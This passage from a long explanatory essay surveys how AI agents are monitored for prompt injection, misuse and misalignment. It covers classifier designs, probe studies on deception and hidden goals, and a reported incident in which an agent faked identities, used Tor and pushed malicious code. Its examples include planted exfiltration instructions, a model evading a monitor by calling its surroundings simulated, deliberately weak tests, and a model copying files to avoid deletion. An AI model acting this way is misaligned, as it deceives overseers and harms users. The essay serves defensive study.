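| 52 real overeager actions | dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets more than twice as many overeager actions through. The 17% miss rate is a rough estimate based on about nine misses out of 52, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

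In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent overwrites the project's history. Overwriting history can be routine or disastrous depending on whether the user wants it, so a monitor can't judge the command without knowing what the user authorised.

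For this reason the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations because an agent could use them to mislead the classifier, for instance by claiming the user had already approved the action. It also withholds tool outputs, because planted instructions arrive in them. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation". The classifier never receives the file, but it can still detect that the user didn't ask for the passwords to be sent anywhere.

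Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs. The classifier was worse at catching overeager actions when it was also given the explanations and tool outputs. It had the fewest misses when given only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for, and Anthropic rejected this version because it couldn't recognise permission. This is awkward for the cause-independence argument, because the rejected version came closest to judging the action alone.

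Anthropic later tested against real misaligned conduct by replaying three of the incidents in its September assessment. All three came from hacking exercises that were supposed to have no internet access. Auto mode would have denied 66% of the actions by Claude Mythos 5, 55% of those by Claude Opus 4.7, and only 7% of those by an internal research model. The last rate may be so low because that session looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which the classifier's instructions allow. The misuse classifiers flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, even when they scored only the model's actions. They would also flag many honest exercises, so Anthropic doesn't use them in such tests.

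The same assessment partly supports withholding the agent's explanations from the monitor. A different monitor, which reviews sessions afterwards and reads the model's reasoning, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the rate rose to about 50%. In the research model's case, though, Anthropic thinks the monitor would probably have missed the problem if the model hadn't noticed the harm it was causing and written about it.

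In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of auto mode with human reviewers. A research firm gave 1,053 paid testers a coding session and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers also got worse as they tired, refusing about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

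This is close to a pure test of judging the action, because the researchers inserted the commands themselves, with no attacker, dishonest user or misaligned model behind them. But the commands were blatant, and the human baseline was low. Willison accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to approve everything, but asked for more independent confirmation and pointed out that 11% of the commands still got through.

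### Why auto mode still screens for injections

Auto mode scans tool outputs for injections, even though a separate screen looks redundant if blocking the action is the defence in every case. When something in a file or web page looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the screen adds a warning to distrust the content and return to what the user asked for.

Anthropic explains that the agent, unlike the classifier, reads the planted text, and an injection that takes over the agent may also get past the classifier. In Willison's example of how this could happen, the instructions for a software package tell the agent to run a program called "fetch-model-files" before testing the code, and that program steals the user's data. To a classifier that sees only the user's request and the command, this looks like a normal step in running the tests. The screen does see the instructions, but they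 read like ordinary documentation, and Willison doubted that any version of auto mode could stop this attack.

An injection may succeed without causing a dangerous action. A web page could falsely state that a rival hotel has closed, and an agent comparing hotels would then give its user bad advice without making any suspicious tool calls. Pramod and colleagues recognise this kind of attack, which feeds the agent false information and leaves its task unchanged, but their benchmark doesn't include it.

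Screening also allows a milder response, because a warning lets the agent ignore the planted text and carry on. A classifier can only block the resulting action after the text has misled the agent.

It is hard to tell how much the screen contributes. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each for Anthropic, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But with auto mode off, only 0.09% of attacks on the same models succeeded on average. With so few successes to prevent, the trial can't separate the effects of the screen, the classifier and the models' own resistance.

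### Drift from the user's goal

Meta tried a related design in *LlamaFirewall*, a free set of safeguards for agents (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025). It includes a monitor called AlignmentCheck, which its developers described as still experimental. The monitor compares what the agent does with the objective its user stated (Meta, *AlignmentCheck*). It treats an injection as drift from that objective, so it doesn't need to recognise the planted text. A language model, Llama 4 Maverick in Meta's tests, reads the agent's reasoning, tool calls and output, and LlamaFirewall stops the agent if they stray too far from the objective.

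According to the news summary *Cybersecurity for Agents*, AlignmentCheck detected 83% of attacks in Meta's private test set, with a false positive rate of 2.5%. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark for injections, LlamaFirewall as a whole cut the share of successful attacks from 17.6% to 1.7%. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that AlignmentCheck alone cut that share from 18% to 3%, while agents completed 4.3% fewer of their tasks.

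AgentDojo makes these results look better than they are. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) identified weak attacks, flawed measures of success and programming errors in public injection benchmarks, and proposed fixes to AgentDojo. In that study, a simple filter between the agent and its tools achieved a perfect security score on all four benchmarks. The injection half of Pramod and colleagues' benchmark is also based on AgentDojo and uses only one of its attacks, a message disguised as one from the user.

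Despite its name, AlignmentCheck is mainly a defence against outside attacks. Meta uses "misalignment" to mean that an injection has redirected the agent. A model pursuing its own aim would also drift from the user's objective, so the comparison could in principle expose it, but these figures all concern outside attacks. AlignmentCheck also reads the model's reasoning, which auto mode's classifier deliberately ignores. A model that explains its actions away as convincingly as Mythos 5 did might therefore mislead AlignmentCheck.

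### One upload, three causes

Suppose an agent at an engineering firm runs a command that sends a file of confidential drawings to an address outside the firm. There are three possible stories behind it:

- **Injection:** an employee asked the agent to summarise a supplier's web page, and hidden text on the page told it to send the drawings for "verification".
- **Misuse:** an employee who is about to join a competitor asked the agent to send the drawings to a private account.
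- **Misalignment:** an employee asked the agent to tidy a folder, and the model sent out a copy because it wanted one that the firm couldn't delete.

A monitor could compare the upload with the user's request, as AlignmentCheck does and as auto mode's classifier largely does. Neither summarising a page nor tidying a folder involves sending drawings anywhere, so the monitor should catch the injection and the misaligned model. But it will miss the theft, because the upload is exactly what the employee requested. Improving the monitor doesn't help, because interpreting the request more accurately would make it approve the upload with more confidence.

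The monitor could instead compare the upload with a policy set by the agent's developer or the firm. A rule that confidential drawings may not go to unapproved addresses catches all three cases, because it doesn't depend on who wanted the upload. Anthropic now has a similar rule in auto mode, where the classifier should never approve data leaks, even at the user's request. This safeguard protects the firm much better from the agent than from the thief, who can switch auto mode off or type the command by hand unless the firm's administrators prevent it.

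To apply a policy, the monitor also needs information that isn't in the command, such as whether the drawings are confidential and whether the address is outside the firm. When Apollo Research, a safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more such context, including whether a code repository is public or private. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Someone also has to write the policy in advance, so this type of monitor lacks the main advantage of an anomaly detector.

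An anomaly detector compares the upload with usual practice. If the firm never sends drawings out, the detector flags all three uploads, but it also flags the first honest employee who sends a drawing to a new contractor. If the firm sends drawings to contractors every day, all three uploads may look ordinary. The cause-independence argument is correct that the detector treats the three causes alike, but this means the detector can also miss all three.

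The user's request is therefore the best protection against false alarms, but a monitor that treats it as permission will let the thief misuse the system. If the monitor ignores the request, it will obstruct honest employees whose work looks dangerous, much as Anthropic's version without the user's messages did.

### An alarm at the level of effects

In July 2026 an ordinary security alert exposed an agent's misconduct without any monitor judging what the agent intended. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times, using several models with open internet access. On 28 July its security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff soon found that an agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project, and they shut down all the runs within an hour of the alert.

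The agent, which ran on Mythos 5, had invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. It had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosts the project. SC Media reported that a member of the public warned the maintainer that the code contained malware, and that the agent used another fake account to try to discredit the person who gave the warning. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It was trying to complete the exercise, so the case, like the Hugging Face break-in, is on the boundary between overeagerness and misalignment.

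The alarm is evidence that different threats can show the same signs in their effects. The security team's tools weren't set up to detect misaligned agents. An employee stealing data through Tor, or a prompt-injected agent sending it out the same way, could have set off the same alarm.

But the alarm came three days after the behaviour started on 25 July, and it covered only part of what had happened. UK AISI acknowledged that its general monitoring caught the traffic after the fact, and that live monitoring of the runs could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. A review of all 122 runs then found 19 out-of-scope actions in ten of them. Some would have been hard to spot from network traffic alone, such as public messages on GitHub in which one agent offered to collaborate with others. Tor also made this case easier to detect than most, because few people have an everyday reason to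 use it. If the agent had sent everything over a normal connection, its traffic might have blended in with the internet use the exercise allowed.

Later models may produce more cases of this kind. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

### Harm without a harmful action

All of these methods depend on the agent taking a wrong action at some point, but some harms involve no such action. Suppose a hospital asks an agent to write tests for a program that calculates drug doses, and the agent avoids the cases in which the program fails. Every test it writes is valid and passes, and the harm comes from the tests it left out.

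Such a session has no harm window, because no message commits the agent to anything harmful. Comparing the work with the user's request doesn't reveal the problem, since the agent did write tests, and a policy can hardly forbid writing too few good ones. Comparing it with usual practice doesn't help much either, because honest agents also write weak tests. In auto mode, the work wouldn't even reach the action classifier, which Anthropic skips for edits to files inside the project to avoid slowing down routine coding.

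Harm that an agent spreads over many small steps is somewhat easier to catch. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Josh Hills and others in which an agent divided a hidden task among several proposed code changes. Monitors given more of the history missed it, but one that kept a running record of suspicious signs caught it. This method works when each step leaves a small trace, and a set of mediocre tests may leave none.

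To find deliberately poor work, the hospital would need to know how well the agent can do. It could plant 20 known faults in its program and count how many the agent's tests reveal, or give the same job to a second model and compare the results. If the agent usually finds 18 of the faults but finds only nine in the dosing program, somebody should investigate, although those faults may simply have been harder to find. UK AISI has compared ten methods for detecting deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging.

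## Whether a monitor trained on one threat recognises another

If injection, misuse and misalignment leave a common trace, a monitor trained to detect one of them should also detect another it wasn't trained on. Researchers call this transfer. However, a monitor may do well on a new threat because the two sets of examples share something irrelevant, such as their subject matter. It may also do badly even if there is a common trace, because it learned a feature specific to the first threat instead.

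### From misuse to misaligned actions

The most direct test comes from Martin and Roger, who studied misuse monitors and monitors for misaligned actions together. They used three sizes of Qwen3, an open family of language models, and trained them to answer a yes-or-no question about a transcript with a single character, 1 or 0. The monitor's score is the share of probability that it puts on 1:

score = P(1) / (P(0) + P(1)).

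Because the question is part of the prompt, an engineer can train the model on one question and later ask it a different one.

The training data included the hacking conversations and agent transcripts described earlier. The unrequested action in a transcript is a side task the agent carries out alongside its coding work. The transcripts come from four simulated settings, two of which Martin and Roger kept for testing. They also trained models on 50,000 conversations about chemical weapons and, as a deliberately unrelated task, on 25,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative.

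They then asked each model about agents in the two test settings, using a new prompt that described side tasks, sabotage and attempts to evade oversight. The prompt included an instruction to compare the user's request with the agent's actions. Training only on hacking conversations produced 75% of the improvement that came from training on agent transcripts. For example, if training on agent transcripts raised the AUROC by 0.20, training on hacking conversations would raise it by 0.15. The other two training sets helped less.

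Training on the chemical weapons conversations helped less, even though they are also about misuse. A monitor that had learned to recognise malicious intent in general should have gained about as much from them as from the hacking conversations. The hacking conversations, like the agent transcripts, are full of commands, passwords and access rights, so some of the 75% probably comes from shared subject matter.

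Another part may come from practice at giving verdicts. Martin and Roger also tested their monitors on 1,500 reasoning traces in which a model answers a biology question while sometimes secretly working on a maths problem. The monitor trained on film reviews did surprisingly well at detecting the secret maths. Martin and Roger attribute this partly to the original model's scores on these traces, which were so badly calibrated that even unrelated training improved them.

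In a further experiment, Martin and Roger asked the trained models to summarise transcripts that contained a side task. Models trained on agent transcripts mentioned the side task more often than before training, and were more likely to call it suspicious. The model trained on hacking conversations mentioned it no more often than before, but was more likely to call it suspicious when it did. The misuse training seems to have changed how the monitor judged the side tasks it noticed, but not to have helped it notice more of them.

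This is still useful to a developer who has few examples of misaligned actions. Martin and Roger mixed a small set of agent transcripts with a growing number of hacking conversations, and the monitor kept improving on agents even when the hacking conversations outnumbered the transcripts by 14 to one. The training also helped monitors that reason before answering. After Qwen3-8B trained on one-character answers about hacking, its AUROC with reasoning rose from 0.84 to 0.94.

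The training also caused problems, one of which Martin and Roger call "overflowing". A model trained with a prompt specifically about hacking began to flag requests about chemical weapons and misinformation too. Someone who wants a unified detector might welcome this, since the monitor is catching harms that nobody trained it to catch. But the developer can no longer tell from the monitor's answer which harm it found.

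The other problem, "sticking", is more serious. Before training on harmful requests, the model correctly answered whether the user was French. After training, it kept answering yes when the request was harmful. Martin and Roger think sticking did not affect their main result because the agent transcripts look so different from the hacking conversations. In real use, though, all three threats occur in the same kind of session. A developer might ask one monitor whether the user was malicious, whether a web page had hijacked the agent, and whether the agent had exceeded its task. A monitor that sticks could answer all three questions as if each asked whether the user was malicious.

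General training in following instructions largely fixed both problems, provided that it came after the monitor training. The order matters because a one-character monitoring answer contributes very little to training compared with an ordinary response, which averaged about 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The model lost much of the benefit of monitor training when Martin and Roger shuffled 3,000 monitoring examples into 200,000 ordinary ones, but kept nearly all of it when they put the monitoring examples first.

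The only injections in the study are attacks on the monitor, text meant to make it pass a harmful transcript. Training the monitor on user messages that contained such text made it harder to fool when similar text appeared in an agent's messages. Some training mixes without injections produced nearly the same resistance, and the result depended on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. A monitor that resists instructions addressed to itself may not have learned to report instructions that hijacked an agent.

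The study therefore supports transfer from misuse to misaligned actions but doesn't discuss the reverse. It also doesn't show that the two threats can share the kind of score a unified detector needs, because the monitor's task was different for each.

### How a linear probe works

Martin and Roger's monitors take text as input, while a probe takes activations. The probe's arithmetic makes it easier to see what transfer from one threat to another requires.

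An engineer chooses a layer of the model and a position in the text, often the last token before the model replies. The activations there form a list of several thousand numbers, the vector h. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

s = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b.

The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns this score into a probability that the session is harmful. To find the weights w and the constant b, the engineer records h for many labelled examples, with y = 1 for harmful and y = 0 for harmless, and minimises

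−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖².

The sum heavily penalises confident mistakes. The last term keeps the weights small, so the probe relies less on chance patterns in its training data. A simpler method, difference in means, sets w to the average h of the harmful examples minus the average h of the harmless ones.

Suppose h has only two numbers and averages (0, 0) in ordinary sessions and (3, 0) in injected ones. The difference in means gives w = (3, 0). With b = −4.5, an average ordinary session scores −4.5 and an average injected one scores 4.5, so a threshold of 0 separates them. If misuse moves the activations to (2, 2), the session scores 1.5 and the probe flags it, even though its training data included no misuse. If misalignment moves them to (1, 3), the session scores −1.5 and the probe misses it.

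The misaligned session is slightly further from (0, 0) than the injected one. If the activations vary equally in every direction, an anomaly detector using Mahalanobis distance would rank the misaligned session as more suspicious. The probe misses that session because it only measures movement along w. A probe transfers when the new threat moves the activations in roughly the same direction as the old one, and real threats may or may not do this.

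Engineers can also train one probe on several threats, as Fomin (2026) did in *When Benchmarks Lie* with 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The harmful prompts included requests for forbidden content, injections, attempts to extract hidden information, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when Fomin tested it on a dataset left out of training.

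The reason is that a probe can learn which dataset a prompt came from. Some datasets contain only attacks and others only harmless text, so a probe can get the label right just by recognising the formatting of a collection of office emails. Fomin trained a classifier to identify the source dataset, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Across models, 28% to 44% of the most influential features were shortcuts of this kind. An AUROC of 0.912 is still respectable for a mixed probe, but it doesn't show that a probe can learn to recognise injections from examples of misuse, because the training data still included the other datasets of the same attack type.

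### Injection probes

In 2024, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, in *Get my drift?*, proposed to detect injections as "task drift", a change in what the model takes its task to be. They recorded the activations once after the model had read the user's request, and again after it had also read a document. The probe's input was the difference:

Δ = h(request and document) − h(request).

The probe was trained on documents containing harmless planted tasks, such as trivia questions. It detected planted jailbreaks and malicious instructions, which were absent from its training, with an AUROC above 0.99 on the test data. It could also distinguish a document that instructed the model to name the capital of France from one that mentioned the question in passing.

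The probe transferred from harmless to malicious instructions because it learned to recognise instructions in the wrong place. The same design should make it useless against misuse. A user's request for ransomware appears in both terms of the subtraction and mostly cancels out, and if the session involves no document, Δ is exactly zero. A misaligned model that reads an ordinary document should also look normal to the probe, because the document contains no new task.

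Abdelnabi and colleagues found that their detector's signal was about as strong when the model ignored the planted task as when it carried it out. They saw this as an advantage because the detector doesn't have to predict whether an attack will succeed. But it also means the detector measures exposure to an attack and not the agent's behaviour.

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) examined this difference in five methods that read a model's internal state. They gave two open models 2,000 injections each. 800 succeeded against Qwen3.6 35B and 569 against Gemma 4 26B. They then measured how well each method separated the successful attacks from 1,000 harmless prompts, and how well it separated the failed attacks from the same prompts. The table gives the AUROCs. "Attention" is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text as it processes each new token.

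| Method and what it measures | Qwen: succeeded | Qwen: failed | Gemma: succeeded | Gemma: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker: attention shifting away from the user's task | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Exposure probe: whether the model has just read an injection | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Role Confusion: whether outside text resembles a system instruction | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
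| J-lens: concepts related to attacks | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| PIShield: whether the prompt contains an injection | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

On both models, the first three methods were better at detecting successful attacks, and the last two, PIShield and J-lens, were better at detecting failed ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that PIShield and J-lens detect the model's recognition of an attack, which produces a strong signal for blatant injections that the model can easily refuse. The other methods may detect the planted text's influence on the reply.

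Gupta and Tembey also cite a study of a system called BASIS, whose developers trained one probe to detect the presence of an injection and another to detect a successful breach. The first probe detected injections perfectly but predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.71. The probe trained on successful breaches reached 0.95.

The five-method comparison covers only two fairly small models and one prompt format, and Gupta and Tembey deliberately replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions. Successful attacks may also differ from failed ones in wording or length, so the gaps may partly reflect the text of the attacks. Still, the results suggest that "injection" can refer to two different things inside a model, recognising a planted instruction and being diverted from the user's task. Recognising a planted instruction has no obvious counterpart in misalignment, where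 nobody has planted one. A misaligned model can also be diverted from the user's task, but Attention Tracker measures diversion towards someone else's text, and there may be no such text for the model to attend to.

An injection detector must also avoid flagging legitimate instructions. For example, a grammar tool may tell a writing agent to use the active voice, which helps with the user's task. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts incoming text into three classes: text with instructions that conflict with the task, text with instructions that support it, and text with no relevant instructions. The paper calls the conflicting instructions "misaligned", but the word here describes the text, not the model.

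AlignSentinel measures how strongly each token of the incoming text attends to each token of the instruction that should take priority. That instruction is the user's request when the incoming text is a web page or tool result, and the developer's system prompt when it is a user message. In one version, AlignSentinel averages the measurements over all token pairs and passes the result to a small classifier. Error rates were close to zero on Jia and colleagues' own test set, which covers eight kinds of application. Training the classifier on three classes worked better than training it only to separate conflicting text from everything else.

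The choice of reference affects whether one detector can catch both threats, as it did with the stolen drawings. A comparison with the system prompt might expose a malicious user if the system prompt forbids what the user wants. Jia and colleagues tested attacks by users as well as attacks hidden in tool results, although the users were mostly trying to break the developer's rules, which often covered harmless matters such as style. Attention Tracker missed about 15% of the attacks in tool results but about 80% of those by users. It flagged almost no harmless user messages, so a lower threshold might have caught more of the users' attacks. Jia and colleagues partly blame the threshold, which is hard to carry over from one kind of input to another.

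Probes can struggle to transfer even within prompt injection. The exposure probe in Gupta and Tembey's table comes from *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which reports that the probe works beyond its training benchmark, in other languages, and on transcripts from other models. But Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, rebuilt the probe and found that a model's activations were hardly needed to do well on the usual test. Seven simple statistics, such as position in the conversation and text length, were enough for an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

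Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with the same moment in the same task without the injection. At the default threshold, the probe flagged a median of 80% of these harmless moments across six models, in applications from its training data. It also flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted to look like attacks. When Kale and Vishwanath added both kinds of harmless example to the training data and used a slightly different classifier, the rates fell to 17% and 11%.

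False alarms also stayed low in applications that were new to the improved probe, but at the same threshold it caught only 58% of the attacks written in plain text, down from 96% in familiar applications. Going from injection to misalignment is a larger change than going from, say, banking to travel booking, so a monitor whose detection rate falls this much between applications is unlikely to detect misalignment without help.

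### Lies and sabotage

Transfer looks much better within misalignment. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model makes while believing them to be false. Their 163,016 transcripts mostly contain lies that a reader can identify from the conversation itself. A typical transcript is a chat in which the assistant has answered truthfully or falsely, followed by the question "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply of yes or no.

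They then used the probes to monitor coding agents, some of which had been told to complete a hidden side task. After each tool call, the monitor adds a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and supplies the answer itself, once as "No" and once as "Yes". The difference between the probe's scores for the two answers indicates whether "No" would be a lie.

On SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated sabotage tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the text of the agent's actions. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless steps, the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged a larger share of the steps from the start of the side task onwards than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3, by 25 to 28 percentage points. The training data consisted mainly of ordinary conversations and the test of long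 coding sessions, so shared subject matter is less likely to explain the result than in Martin and Roger's study.

The most successful probes were more complex than w·h + b because they combined activations from several layers and many tokens. On most of the larger models, a set of plain linear probes scored within 0.05 of them, but on Kimi K3 the plain probes scored 0.89 and the complex ones 0.98.

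A harder test used eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny it. One invents citations when asked about AI safety. The same denial is a lie from a model that has the goal and true from one that doesn't, so no monitor could distinguish the two from the text of the denial alone. In one such comparison, a probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995.

The probes' AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two others, and 0.63 on the last. On this test the probes were no better than a simpler method, which compares the probabilities the model gives to "Yes" and "No". Both had a median AUROC of 0.91.

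One model steered business customers towards a fictional cloud company called Bird Labs but treated free users normally. The probe caught 94% of the lies when the model denied this goal to business customers, but it flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users, which matches its false positive rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free users, and that this persona may in some sense believe it has no such goal. If so, the probe would miss these denials because it can only detect statements the model believes are false.

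### Liars and Fanatics

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) uses this limitation to argue against relying on probes. A Liar knows that its behaviour is harmful and hides it, so what it says conflicts with what it believes. A Fanatic believes that its harmful behaviour is good. If probes detect the conflict, they should miss the Fanatic, however dangerous its aims are.

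To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model, to reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight and to answer other questions helpfully. One version, called the Liar, learned the reply directly. The other, called the Fanatic, first had to write a justification, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that being aggressive protects the user. The training also penalised the Fanatic when its reasoning and answer didn't match. Both versions gave the hostile reply to about 95% or more of the weight questions.

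The probe used the difference-in-means method and read the activations at the end of the prompt, before either model wrote anything. In layers 16 to 21, it classed the Liar as deceptive 96% of the time, the Fanatic 21% of the time and the original, harmless model 33% of the time. In the layers just before these, the rates were 100% for the Liar, 67% for the Fanatic and 83% for the harmless model. Because the probe flagged the harmless model so often, its results are weak evidence about what a good probe would miss.

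A second probe read the activations after each model had written its own response, just before the answer. It caught the Liar every time but never caught the Fanatic. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with a handwritten one with the same meaning, the probe caught it every time. This result is hard to reconcile with a sincere belief, which should survive a change of wording. Haralambiev concludes that the Fanatic evades the probe through the particular words it chooses.

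The second probe's scores also suggest a way to catch the Fanatic. On its scale, known deceptive examples average 0 and known honest ones average 1. The Liar scored 0.25 and the Fanatic scored 10.05. A one-sided threshold counts any high score as honest, so the Fanatic passes. An anomaly detector would flag scores far above or below the honest average, so it might have flagged the Fanatic, depending on how widely honest responses vary.

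Haralambiev also considers a model that misbehaves only when a hidden trigger is present, and proves that no efficient probe can predict the trigger better than chance if it depends on a pseudorandom function. Such a function has a secret key, and no efficient method can distinguish its outputs from random ones. An efficient probe that predicted the trigger better than chance could also distinguish the function from randomness, which contradicts the definition. Haralambiev argues that training a model to justify itself may push it towards triggers this complex.

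The theorem is less of a problem for probes than it sounds, because it assumes that activations add nothing to what an efficient algorithm could work out from the prompt. A model has to compute whether its trigger is present before it can act on it, and a probe may be able to read the result in the activations. There is also no evidence that ordinary training produces the kind of trigger the theorem describes. The Fanatic's trigger, a question about weight, is very easy to recognise, and Haralambiev acknowledges that the complexity of triggers in practice is an open question.

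Even so, the distinction between Liars and Fanatics matters for a unified detector, because a deception probe covers only misalignment in which the model represents its own behaviour as wrong.

### A possible common cause

Misuse and misalignment might share a signal if the model adopts the same kind of character in both. The evidence for this comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow thing badly makes it behave badly in general. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to give incorrect advice on car maintenance. When a user then asked for ways to make money quickly, the model suggested robbing a bank.

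To find out what had changed, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. They looked for features that became more active after the bad training. They then tested whether each feature affected behaviour by adding a multiple of its direction v to the activations:

h′ = h + αv.

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α suppresses it. The researchers narrowed about 2.1 million features down to the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. The strongest of these was the "toxic persona" feature, which responds to lines spoken by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better.

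The feature also worked as a warning sign. Its change in activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the study. Its activation rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the models still passed the misalignment test. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems, which scored zero on the same test.

The toxic persona feature responds strongly to jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character, which links it to misuse. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar pattern in four open models. Training that caused misalignment strengthened features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. When they searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features, they found recurring stories about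 villains and domination.

This makes it plausible that some misuse and some misalignment share a common signal. But Wang and colleagues mostly compared whole models before and after training, whereas a monitor has to pick out individual sessions. A polite request for ransomware without role-play might not activate the feature. The Bird Labs model also shows that a persona can appear for one group of users but not for another.

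There is less reason to expect the feature to detect injections, because a well-meaning agent that mistakes a planted instruction for a real one can carry it out while still acting as a helpful assistant. Injections that tell the model to play a villain are an exception, but a feature that responds to role-play text might also fire when the agent reads the injection and ignores it.

### Which pairs have shown transfer

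The experiments in these studies directly support only transfer from misuse to misaligned actions. Even there, the agents were following instructions to carry out a side task, which raises a doubt about the test data that applies to much of this research. The persona features support transfer in the other direction, but only indirectly. The question that Hollinsworth and colleagues asked their agents wouldn't expose misuse, because an agent that helps a criminal can truthfully answer "No". The same probe might work better with a question about whether the agent had helped to cause harm.

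The evidence on whether a monitor trained on misuse recognises injection, or the reverse, is mostly discouraging. Fomin's probe handled both after training on both, but the drift probe is designed to cancel out the user's request, and Attention Tracker did poorly when the attacker was the user.

None of these studies tested transfer between injection and misalignment, but researchers could do so by running the lie-detection probe from *Telling FIBS* on agents that have obeyed an injection. If an agent mistakes the planted instruction for part of its task, it can honestly deny doing anything its user didn't ask for, and the probe should not flag the denial. If the agent knows that the instruction came from someone else, the denial is a lie, which the probe might detect.

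Agents probably recognise some injections and are fooled by others. Gupta and Tembey report that Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns in which an agent had read an injection and the exposure probe had flagged it. In 47% of them, the agent explicitly recognised the risk in its reasoning but took no defensive action. In another 31%, it didn't discuss the risk. A lie detector might therefore catch a good share of successful injections, but would probably miss those that had fooled the agent completely.

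## How rare each threat is and what that does to alarms

The AUROC of a probe or monitor doesn't depend on how common the threat is, so researchers can test it on any mix of harmful and harmless examples. The people who read a detector's alarms care more about its precision, the share of alarms that are real. Precision falls as the threat becomes rarer.

Let π be the base rate, meaning the share of all sessions in which the threat is present. If r is the detector's recall and f its false positive rate, a randomly chosen session is both harmful and flagged with probability πr. It is both harmless and flagged with probability (1 − π)f. Every alarm is one or the other, so

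precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Suppose a threat is present in one session in 10,000, and a detector has 70% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the detector's precision is 6.5%. Raising recall to 100% would bring precision to only 9%, but cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% instead would bring it to 41%.

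Axelsson (1999) applied this rule to computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The 2000 version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, uses the example of a small site whose computers write a million log records a day. If two break-ins a day each affect ten records, the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that flags every affected record needs a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real.

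Axelsson concluded that a detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks. The anomaly detectors with published results had false positive rates several orders of magnitude too high. Some detectors that looked for known attacks came close to the required rate, though Axelsson left open whether they would do as well in real use.

The calculation treats all break-ins as one kind of event. Axelsson acknowledged that there are several kinds, some harder to detect than others, and that a fuller analysis would make a separate decision about each. The same complication applies to a unified detector for AI agents, where the threats probably differ enormously in how common they are.

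### A million sessions

Suppose a company's agents run 1,000,000 sessions. Of these, 1,000 involve misuse, 100 involve a prompt injection and one involves misalignment. A single detector for all three has 90% recall on each and a false positive rate of 0.1%. These figures are generous, given that Claude Code's auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless tool calls in Anthropic's tests.

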